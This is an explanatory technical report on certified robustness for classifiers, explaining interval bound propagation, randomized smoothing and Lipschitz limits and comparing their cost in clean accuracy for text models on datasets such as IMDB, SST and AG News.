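# The accuracy cost of certified robustness for text, audio, tabular and graph models

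## What is a robustness certificate, and how is its cost in accuracy measured?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, match a sound clip to a spoken word, or approve or refuse a loan application. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier switch its answer even when a person would see no difference that matters. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples and have designed defences against them for more than a decade, but stronger attacks later broke many of those defences. Certified robustness is the part of the field that relies on proofs instead of test results. A robustness certificate is a proof that no input change in a stated set can change a model's prediction.

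Models trained to receive many certificates tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than models trained without that aim. Most measurements of this drop in accuracy come from image classification, where an attacker makes small changes to the brightness of pixels. In other settings, an attacker might swap words in a review, edit a field in a record or add a link to a network of accounts, and certifying against these changes may reduce accuracy by a different amount.

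### Proofs, attacks and two kinds of accuracy

Every certificate covers a set of altered inputs, called the perturbation set. For numerical data, researchers usually choose a ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original, measured by ℓ∞ (the largest change to any one coordinate), ℓ2 (straight-line distance) or ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes). For text, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a discrete set in which an attacker may replace every word with any word from a list of similar ones. Other sets for sequences use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Discrete sets are finite but usually large. The median film review in the data of Jia and colleagues has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to check one by one.

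Li, Xie and Li (2020) state certification as a minimisation problem in their survey *SoK*. The model gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For each rival class, the problem is to find the lowest value, anywhere in the perturbation set, of the true class's score minus the rival's. If that value is above zero for every rival, no permitted change alters the prediction. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for common networks, so computing time can grow extremely fast with network size. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum, which is easier to obtain. A positive bound proves that the true class outscores the rival throughout the set, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose. Methods that always reach a definite answer are called complete verification.

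A certificate shows that a prediction stays the same under any allowed change to the input, not that the prediction is correct. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a classifier that returns the same class for everything earns a certificate at every input but is still a bad classifier. Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction.

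A user would most like to know a model's true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right under every permitted change, whether or not anyone can prove it. Attack accuracy, the share that the model still gets right when an attack searches for a change that fools it, is an upper bound, because a better search might succeed on some of the surviving inputs. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), the model still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of a standard attack, restarted ten times, but exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the model classify it as a two. Certified accuracy, the share that a method can prove the model gets right under every permitted change, is a lower bound, because the method may be unable to prove this for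 some robust inputs. Hence certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy. Recent work such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports clean, attack and certified accuracy side by side.

The range between certified accuracy and attack accuracy can be narrow or too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network they trained for certification had 97.89% attack accuracy and 97.77% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy was known to about a tenth of a percentage point. Their normally trained network had 72.28% attack accuracy, but they could not prove a useful lower bound on its robust accuracy.

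Certified accuracy also depends on the verification method and its computing budget. For one network on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, changes of up to 2/255 per pixel), Gowal and colleagues certified 44.1% of the test set with a fast bound and 50.0% with an exact solver that had ten minutes per image, although the network's clean accuracy was the same in both cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes complete (exact) verification as a major bottleneck for further progress with networks trained to be certifiable.

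The certificates described here cover evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes the input at test time. Poisoning attacks change the training data, so they require certificates that cover changes to the training set.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit of a network, layer by layer, from limits on its input. Take a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b. Write each input interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half its width. Then

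new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs drop out of the radius because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction hurts.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and constant 0.1, and its inputs are 0.6 and 0.4, each of which can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The centre of its output interval is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1 and the radius is (2 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.5, so its value lies between −0.4 and 0.6. The next step is usually an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying such a function to the two ends of the interval gives the new interval, which with ReLU is 0 to 0.6. At the last layer, the certificate holds if the lower limit for the true class is above the upper limit for every other class.

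These limits are always valid but often far too wide, because IBP ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights and inputs as the one above, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but IBP treats the two intervals of 0 to 0.6 as independent and returns −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers this extra width accumulates until the limits on an ordinary network are too wide to be informative.

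What rescued the method was training. It costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, so it can run at every training step. Gowal and colleagues minimised

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss),

where the worst-case loss uses the lower limit for the true class and the upper limits for all the others. They began with κ = 1 and a perturbation radius of zero, then slowly lowered the first and raised the second. Networks trained this way adapt until their intervals become narrow.

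### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of a model. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the most frequent class and derives a certificate from that class's frequency. The model that classifies the copies is the base classifier. In the commonest version, the alteration is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the base classifier returns the top class with probability at least p, and p exceeds one half, the smoothed prediction is constant within the ℓ2 radius

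R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of that distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64. With σ still 0.5, R is about 1.16 at p = 0.99 and about 0.13 at p = 0.6.

Moving the input by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ, and some land where the base classifier gives another answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability p at the original point, this probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move, and stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). This result does not depend on the base classifier's architecture. Other kinds of noise give other certificates. For uniform noise between −λ and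 λ, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) list an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p − ½) in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*.

For a neural network, p is unknown and has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence limit, a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The certificate uses this limit in place of p. If 900 of 1,000 copies fall in the top class, the limit is about 0.87 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.56, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be 0.9. With 90,000 of 100,000, the limit is 0.897 and the radius 0.63. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is slightly below 1, which caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ.

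If the limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and returns no class. Prediction without a certificate can also abstain when two classes are nearly tied. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues saw abstentions at σ = 0.25 on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They needed 110 seconds to certify one image, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names this time as the method's main weakness. For ensembles of very simple decision trees, Horváth and colleagues computed p exactly, without sampling.

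### Lipschitz limits

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A certificate follows from it in a few lines. Let m be the margin, the difference between the top two class scores, and let an attacker move the input by an ℓ2 distance ‖δ‖. The vector of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. To overturn the prediction, the attacker must close the gap, and the most efficient way is to split the movement evenly, pushing the top score down and the runner-up up by L‖δ‖/√2 each. The gap shrinks by at most √2 × L‖δ‖. The prediction is therefore constant within the radius

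R = m / (√2 × L).

If the scores are 3 and 1 and L = 2, the radius is about 0.71. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this rule to certify networks too large for the exact solvers of the time.

A small valid L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits of single layers gives a limit for the whole network, so ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change to a real input that much. In one normally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a limit about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. Their remedy is again a change to training. They add √2 × c × L to every wrong class's score before computing the loss, where c is the radius they want, so the model must either widen its margins or lower L. Other designs fix L through the architecture. Some also have the model abstain in a strip between neighbouring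 classes.

### Where the accuracy goes

Training for certificates makes a model fit the data less closely. The worst-case loss penalises units with widely spread limits, and an easy way to keep limits narrow is to use small weights and ignore features that are informative but sensitive. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is very large, the best solution is a constant function. The strength of this effect depends on the weight given to the worst-case term, so one training method yields a curve of possible results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) traced such curves for image models and often found settings that beat earlier published results on both clean and certified accuracy. Some of the accuracy loss in older papers therefore probably came from poor tuning rather than the training method.

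Interval bounds and Lipschitz limits reduce accuracy by restricting the architecture. They are hard to propagate through some layers and become loose in deep networks, so researchers have often certified small models where larger ones would classify better. Smoothing doesn't restrict the architecture, but it lowers accuracy at prediction time because the base classifier sees only noisy copies of the input. Raising the noise level σ increases the certified radius but makes the copies harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that suggest a trade-off of this kind is inherent to smoothed models.

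Abstentions also lower clean accuracy because they don't count as correct answers. When abstentions result from sampling, using more noisy copies of the input eliminates most of them. But extra computation at prediction time can't recover accuracy lost to the training objective or the noise.

### Two measures of loss

The measured loss in accuracy depends on which model the certified model is compared with. The same-model loss is the clean accuracy of the normally trained model minus that of the certified model with the same architecture and data. It isolates the effect of certification on that model. The best-model loss is the clean accuracy of the best unrestricted model for the task minus that of the certified model, and it is closer to what a user gives up.

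The two can disagree badly. Imagine a small network for sorting film reviews that reaches 82% clean accuracy after normal training and 80% after certified training, while the best available language model reaches 95%. The same-model loss is 2 points and certification looks cheap. The best-model loss is 15 points, because the small network was the only one that the method could handle. Now suppose someone smooths the large model instead and gets 88%. Its same-model loss is 7 points, more than three times that of the small network, yet it is the more accurate certified model by 8 points. (How much either one can certify is a separate matter.)

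Real comparisons show a similar spread. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 image models with adversarial training, a defence that trains on attacked inputs and gives no certificates. Across four benchmarks, their clean accuracy averaged 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of a normally trained model with the same or a related architecture, and 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best model on record. Papers on robust models seldom report a baseline, so readers can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% reflects a loss of 2 points or 10. Bunzel therefore had to use the baseline of a related architecture for about half of the models.

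An accuracy loss is also hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation set, because a low loss may reflect either a good method or an undemanding set. At radius zero, every correct prediction is automatically certified, and the loss generally rises as the set grows. Different kinds of sets have no common scale, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and a list of eight synonyms per word cannot be ranked from the numbers alone.

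Certification is slow, so researchers often certify only a sample of the test set, which makes the measured accuracy less precise. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images. A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 inputs has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, compared with about 1 point on 10,000. A loss of 2 points on 500 inputs is a net difference of ten inputs.

Results on unbalanced data also need to be compared with a model that always predicts the most common class. If 90% of the records in a fraud dataset are honest, this model has 90% clean accuracy and 90% certified accuracy at any radius, but it detects no fraud.

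## What do interval bounds and Lipschitz limits cost text classifiers?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs limits on every input value. These can be set directly for pixels, but words have no numeric scale. Nothing lies halfway between "film" and "movie", and an attacker has different options for each word. In 2019, two research groups adapted IBP to text and measured how training for these bounds affects clean accuracy.

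### From synonym lists to boxes

Jia and colleagues took their synonym lists from a word-embedding space that places antonyms far apart. An attacker may replace a word with any of its eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit. At test time, a language model removes replacements that would make the text much less plausible, but the classifier is trained to withstand the full lists. The attacker may replace every word in a review, but only once each, so repeated substitutions cannot gradually change a word's meaning.

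Jia and colleagues needed a defence that keeps words distinct. A simpler one would give all neighbouring words the same representation, but if A is a neighbour of B and B of C, then all three must share it. They found that this would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

A text classifier turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. For each coordinate, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest values among the vectors of the word and its permitted replacements. These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all these vectors, and IBP then proceeds as it does for pixels.

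Most of such a box can be empty. Suppose a classifier uses vectors with two coordinates and places "film" at (1, 1), "movie" at (2, 3), "cinema" at (3, 2) and "picture" at (4, 4), and an attacker may swap any of these words for any other. Both coordinates run from 1 to 4, so the box is a square of area 9. The words are the corners of a parallelogram of area 3, which leaves two-thirds of the box outside it. Suppose a unit then computes the first coordinate minus the second, plus 2. It returns 2, 1, 3 and 2 for the four words, but −1 at the corner (1, 4), where there is no word. If a positive value means the correct class, the prediction is robust, but IBP cannot prove it because the box includes that corner.

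With more coordinates, the region between a word and its replacements fills less of the box. Jia and colleagues started from vectors of 300 numbers. A word with eight replacements gives nine points, which span at most eight dimensions, so the region between them takes up none of the box's volume.

To fix this, they passed each word vector through a learned layer before drawing the box. If that layer contains the unit from the example, the unit's interval runs from 1 to 3 and the certificate holds. If the box is drawn first, the interval runs from −1 to 5. Without the learned layer, or with the box drawn before it, no convolutional network on film reviews exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data, slightly above the 50% that a constant answer would get on two equally common classes.

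### Products, softmax and the training loss

Language models also use two operations, gating and attention, that earlier interval methods for image networks did not cover. An LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, multiplies its memory by "gates" that control how much it keeps. Attention compares words through sums of products, then uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

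The product of two numbers that each lie in an interval always reaches its extremes at the intervals' end points. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the four products of the end points and keep the smallest and the largest. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

Softmax gives a word its largest weight when its own score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible:

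upper limit for word c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓ_j)),

where u_c is the upper limit on the word's score and the sum runs over the lower limits ℓ_j of the other words. The lower limit on the weight reverses the roles. With two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Each limit is exact on its own, but IBP then treats the two weights as independent and allows both to be 0.73, although real weights can never add up to 1.46.

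Jia and colleagues trained with the same weighted sum of ordinary and worst-case loss as Gowal and colleagues, giving the worst case a weight of 0.8 for film reviews. They started with boxes of zero size and gradually enlarged them. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on development data from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler model. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in normal training.

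### The loss on film reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same filters to every short window of neighbouring words, to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its clean accuracy was 89% after normal training and 81% after certified training, a loss of 8 points. With certified training, its certified accuracy was 74.2% on 1,000 random test reviews. The normally trained CNN labelled only 7.9% correctly under attack.

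Their second dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A bag-of-words model, which adds up word vectors and ignores their order, fell from 83% to 79% clean accuracy and reached 72.7% certified accuracy. The loss was half as large as on IMDB, but the attacker could change only the second sentence, whereas IMDB reviews can be hundreds of words long. The models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

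Loose bounds at test time explain little of the IMDB result. Under a strong attack, the certified CNN's accuracy was 75.0%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. The loss occurs during training, where the certified CNN underfits. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is below the normally trained network's accuracy on unseen reviews. Jia and colleagues tried deeper and wider networks, but these still fitted the training data poorly.

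They suggest that the many permitted replacements may act as noise, but note that a large enough network should be able to fit noisy data. Better optimisation or tighter bounds might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, although a simple lack of capacity is unlikely because larger networks did not help.

The attacks that still fooled the certified network mostly did so on borderline reviews. Of the development-set reviews that it classified correctly before an attack but incorrectly after, only 14% were ones where it had initially been more than 70% confident in the right answer. For the normally trained network, the share was 92%.

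The test may make the certified models look more robust than they are. Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside their 50,000-word vocabulary, because a model could otherwise be certified by relying on words that the attacker is not allowed to change. But 24,389 of the words they kept have no permitted replacement either. Certified training still encourages a model to rely on these words, and an attacker with a longer synonym list could exploit that.

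### Fewer changes at a time

Letting an attacker replace every word is a severe test. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead allows a small number δ of changes per text. In one version the attacker replaces words with synonyms, and in the other it replaces characters with their neighbours on an American keyboard, as in "you've sern them a million times".

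To account for this limit, Huang and colleagues use a simplex instead of a box around each word, which would let every word change at once. They list every version of the text with exactly one substitution and multiply each change by δ. The simplex with the original and these scaled versions as its corners contains every text with up to δ substitutions. They pass the corners through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of each unit, and continue with ordinary IBP.

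Suppose a unit sums contributions from ten words, and any one substitution can lower its value by at most 1. Using a separate box for each word allows a drop of 10. With δ = 3, each corner of the simplex changes one word by three times the real amount, so the largest drop is 3, the same as three real substitutions can cause.

Huang and colleagues trained shallow CNNs on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, and on AG News, which contains news items sorted by topic. Both datasets were small enough for them to try every permitted change, so they could compute true robust accuracy instead of a lower bound. The table gives their results as percentages.

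| Data and permitted changes | Clean, normal training | Clean, IBP training | Same-model loss | True robust, normal training | True robust, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8 | 81.7 | 3.1 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| SST, up to 3 typos | 79.8 | 74.2 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 73.1 |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | 89.5 | 87.6 | 1.9 | 65.1 | 87.1 |

On SST, the loss was larger for typos, which permit up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence, than for synonyms, which permit up to about 5,000. The number of versions doesn't fully explain the losses, because AG News items have up to 260,000 versions with two typos but had the smallest loss of the three. News items are longer, so one or two typos probably leave more of the evidence for the topic intact.

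The first row also shows an option that image classifiers lack. Because text changes are discrete, a normally trained network can be certified by running it on every version of a sentence, which takes up to 5,136 runs. This certifies 69.8% of the SST sentences with no loss of clean accuracy. IBP training raises robust accuracy by 6.7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 points. For typos, exhaustive checking is no substitute for IBP training, because the normally trained network is correct on all versions of only 10.3% of sentences.

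An alternative, training on attacked examples, lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points on SST with typos, but it left the network much less robust than it appeared. The network's accuracy was 74.9% under attack but only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues checked its robustness exhaustively.

IBP certified few sentences for networks without certified training. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms lay too far apart, which made the simplex too large. When they switched to word vectors that place synonyms closer together, the share of sentences IBP could certify for a normally trained network rose by up to 33.2%, with a mild drop in clean accuracy. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in how a model represents words. This agrees with what Jia and colleagues found when they removed their learned layer.

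### Recurrent networks and transformers

Both groups worked mainly with shallow models, and Huang and colleagues expected their bounds to loosen with depth. Even a one-layer LSTM is deep in this sense, because information from the first word passes through a step of computation for every later word. Jia and colleagues' LSTM reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, 11 points below their CNN. In a separate test on sequences of three to ten words, an LSTM learned to compare the first word with the last and achieved 100% certified accuracy, even though an attacker could replace every word in between. The method can therefore certify a model that has to remember an early word, at least over sequences much shorter than film reviews.

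Jia and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the LSTM. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports figures for similar networks with the same limit of eight neighbours, although it measures closeness in a different vector space. On IMDB, IBP training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 81.7%, almost exactly the loss reported in 2019, and the LSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, the CNN fell from 72.6% to 63.1% and the LSTM from 74.7% to 54.3%. The LSTM's loss of 20.4 points was more than twice the CNN's.

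Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they enclose each unit between two linear functions of its input, rather than two numbers, which lets shared terms cancel later. For example, if a neuron's value z lies between −0.4 and 0.6 before ReLU, then ReLU(z) lies between 0.6z and 0.6z + 0.24. If a later unit subtracts an identical neuron from this one, the 0.6z terms cancel and the difference is bounded between −0.24 and 0.24. IBP would bound it between −0.6 and 0.6.

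Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the winning tool was built on auto_LiRPA, a library of such bounds that supports recurrent networks and transformers. Transformers are the attention-based architecture used in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and in its successors. Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) developed methods that verify transformers against synonym substitutions. Verifying a finished model does not change its clean accuracy, so weak bounds lower only its certified accuracy.

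On a model the size of BERT, simple intervals soon become too wide to be useful. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities. If two factors each lie between −w and w, their product lies between −w² and w², so doubling w quadruples the width of the product's interval. Softmax then turns scores into attention weights. With ten words whose scores all lie between −3 and 3, the interval for each weight runs from about 0.0003 to 0.98, so a word could receive almost all of the attention or almost none. The smaller version of BERT stacks 12 such layers. If each layer tripled the width of the intervals, the final intervals would be about 530,000 times as wide as the initial ones.

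Certified training narrows intervals in small networks, but BERT's accuracy comes from weights learned from a large body of text. Training that forces every interval to be narrow would probably have to overwrite much of what BERT learned from that text. Even specialised verifiers have had trouble with softmax and products of activations. Brix and colleagues report that the competition version of Marabou gave unsound results on image transformers, which contain both operations.

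Certified training lowered the IMDB accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN by 8 points from its normal 89%. These methods are confined to small models, so the loss is larger when measured against the best unrestricted model. If that model reached, say, 95%, the loss would be 14 points. Huang and colleagues' baselines have the same limitation. They describe their normally trained SST network as on par with earlier work, and one of the systems they cite, with 85.4% accuracy, dates from 2013. Jia and colleagues listed a provably robust model with state-of-the-art clean accuracy as an open problem.

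### A Lipschitz limit for edit distance

Interval methods assume an input of fixed length. Synonym lists and typos leave the length of a text unchanged, but the methods fail when an attacker can insert or delete characters, because this shifts everything that follows. They also fail if any character may appear at any position, because the box around a text then contains every text of that length.

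*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduces LipsLev, a method that limits how much the difference between two class scores can change per single-character edit, without using boxes. (Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance.) LipsLev applies to convolutional classifiers that turn characters into vectors, pass them through one or more convolutional layers, add up the results over all positions and compute class scores from the total.

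Edit distance compares strings of characters, but inside the network there are only sequences of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bridge this gap with a distance that may insert zero vectors into either sequence to align the two, and then adds up the remaining differences. They follow one edit through the network under this distance:

1. An insertion or deletion changes the sequence by at most the length of the longest character vector. A replacement changes it by at most the largest distance between two character vectors. Call the larger of these two numbers M(E).
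2. A convolutional filter of width q uses each character in q windows, each time with a different matrix of weights. The layer can therefore multiply the change by at most the sum of the q matrices' norms, M(K).
3. ReLU and the addition over positions cannot increase the change. The last layer multiplies it by at most ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖, the size of the difference between the weights of the two classes.

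The limit G on the change per edit is the product of these factors, with one M(K) for each convolutional layer. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the score difference divided by G, rounded down. Suppose M(E) = 1.2, the only convolutional layer has ten matrices of norm 0.5, so M(K) = 5, and the class weights differ by 0.8. Then G = 1.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 4.8. A score difference of 12 gives 12/4.8 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2, so no two edits can change the prediction.

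Normally trained networks have values of G that are far too large for this, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer by its own limit throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, they trained the same one-layer network with and without this restriction and tested both on 1,000 held-out sentences. The restriction lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6% when they measured vectors by ℓ2 length, and from 89.0% to 62.8% with ℓ∞. These losses of 20.6 and 26.2 points are several times the loss from IBP training on SST with synonyms or typos.

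On SST-2, the restricted ℓ2 network had only 7.2% certified accuracy at distance 1, while a classifier that always chose the more common class would have had about 55.7% at any distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried replacing the hard limit with a penalty on G in the loss. Weak penalties left almost nothing certified, and the strongest produced nearly constant classifiers.

On AG News, LipsLev had 74.80% clean accuracy, 38.80% certified accuracy at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2, averaged over three training runs and measured on 1,000 news items. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report no results for an unrestricted network on this dataset. Huang and colleagues' normally trained character CNN had 89.5% clean accuracy, which suggests a loss of roughly 15 points, although the two networks differ in their details. AG News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that always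 chose the same topic would have 25% certified accuracy, which LipsLev exceeds at distance 1 but not at distance 2.

Part of the shortfall comes from the proof rather than the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same AG News network on every text one edit away from each item. The network classified all of these texts correctly for 62.07% of items, more than 23 points above what the Lipschitz limit certified. This exhaustive check took 29 seconds per item, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and was infeasible for two edits. An adapted form of IBP certified 29.10% for one edit, but the number of possible edits made IBP training impractical, so that figure comes from a network not trained for interval bounds.

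Results were much better on long articles. On a dataset of fake and genuine news, the ℓ1 version had 95.90% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 88.93% at distance 1, 75.97% at distance 2 and 4.27% at distance 10. The certified AG News items were also longer on average than the rest (259 characters versus 228). The network adds up evidence over all positions, so its score difference can grow with the length of a text, whereas the limit on the effect of one edit does not.

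LipsLev's main limitation is that it covers only convolutional models, and adding layers to these lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending it to transformers. Transformers usually read chunks of several characters, called tokens, and one edit can change how a text splits into them. Without tokenization, transformers do poorly on character-level tasks. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its output depends on products of its inputs and can become arbitrarily sensitive as the inputs grow. Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to edits within a given distance for any architecture, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

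### Limits on derivatives

In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), Bouri and Saoud apply sensitivity limits to word substitution. They object that IBP is slow and restrictive, and that most certified defences assume knowledge of the attacker's synonym list. Their growth bound matrix (GBM) contains an upper limit on how fast each output coordinate of a layer can change with each input coordinate. Training penalises the sum of these limits. The limits do not depend on a particular synonym list because they apply to any replacement whose vector is close enough to the original.

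Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026 with S-GBT, which also limits second derivatives, or how quickly the sensitivity changes. They compared both methods with normal and IBP training. The table shows the clean accuracy of each in per cent.

| Training | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, LSTM | Yahoo! Answers, CNN | Yahoo! Answers, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7 | 89.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| IBP | 81.7 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 54.3 |
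| GBM | 90.2 | 89.6 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 | 88.4 | 63.3 | 66.4 |

GBM appears to lower accuracy very little, and S-GBT lowers it by 0.7 to 10.3 points, but neither figure measures the accuracy lost to certification. Bouri and colleagues describe their results as certified robust accuracy, but they measure accuracy under three attacks. They compute the derivative limits for the convolutional layer or the last step of the LSTM, not for the path from the whole text to the class scores, and they do not report for how many inputs the limits prove robustness.

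Their theorem does bound the change in an output F when the input changes by δ:

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|,

where M_j limits the first derivatives and T_jk the second. But if M_j is a valid limit everywhere between the two inputs, the first sum is already sufficient. The second sum can only widen the bound, so for a given network S-GBT proves no more than GBM. Any benefit must come from the way the extra penalty changes the network during training.

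The attack results also need care, because Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack as a share of the inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand. For the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT has 90.7% under one attack and GBM has 67.3%, a difference of 23.4 points. Multiplying these figures by clean accuracy (63.3% for S-GBT and 72.8% for GBM) gives about 57% and 49% of all inputs, which reduces the difference to 8 points. This calculation assumes that every row uses the same definition, but the figures for the other methods may be shares of all inputs. Only S-GBT ever has a higher accuracy under attack than on clean inputs, and the IBP figures for IMDB (81.7% clean, about 76% under attack) closely resemble those that Jia and colleagues measured on all inputs. If the GBM figure is also a share of all inputs, GBM is the more robust method in this comparison, at 67% to 57%, and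 it has the higher clean accuracy too.

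## What does randomized smoothing cost text classifiers?

Unlike interval bounds and Lipschitz limits, randomized smoothing works with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture and more thorough training. Smoothed classifiers therefore start from a higher accuracy. How much they lose depends mainly on how accurate the base classifier is on noisy text.

Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so researchers have replaced words with random synonyms, masked them, deleted them, or added noise to the vectors inside the network. The kind of noise determines which changes the certificate covers.

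### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) defends against Jia and colleagues' attacker, who may replace every word in a text with a synonym from a known list. To make each noisy copy of the text, SAFER replaces every word with one drawn at random from that word's noise set of up to K related words.

If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the copies draw from the noise set of "movie" instead. Suppose each set has 100 words and the two share 98 of them. The swap can then change the probability of any class by at most 0.02. For several words, the overlaps multiply. Let Q be the product, over all words in the text, of the smallest overlap between a word's noise set and that of any of its synonyms. No attack can change a class's probability by more than 1 − Q. In the worst case the top class loses this much and the runner-up gains it, so the certificate holds if

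(top probability) − (runner-up probability) > 2(1 − Q).

If a review has 20 words with synonyms and every overlap is 98%, Q is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the top class must lead by more than 0.66. With two classes, it needs more than 83% of the votes. If the overlaps were 95%, the required lead would be more than 1.28, which is impossible.

The number K controls these overlaps. Ye and colleagues link synonyms into chains, so if A is a synonym of B and B is a synonym of C, all three belong to one group. In a group of K words or fewer, every word has the whole group as its noise set, so swaps within the group don't affect the votes. In a larger group, each word gets its K nearest members. Raising K makes the sets overlap more but adds less closely related words to the copies.

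Ye and colleagues varied K for a CNN on IMDB film reviews. The table gives their results as percentages.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
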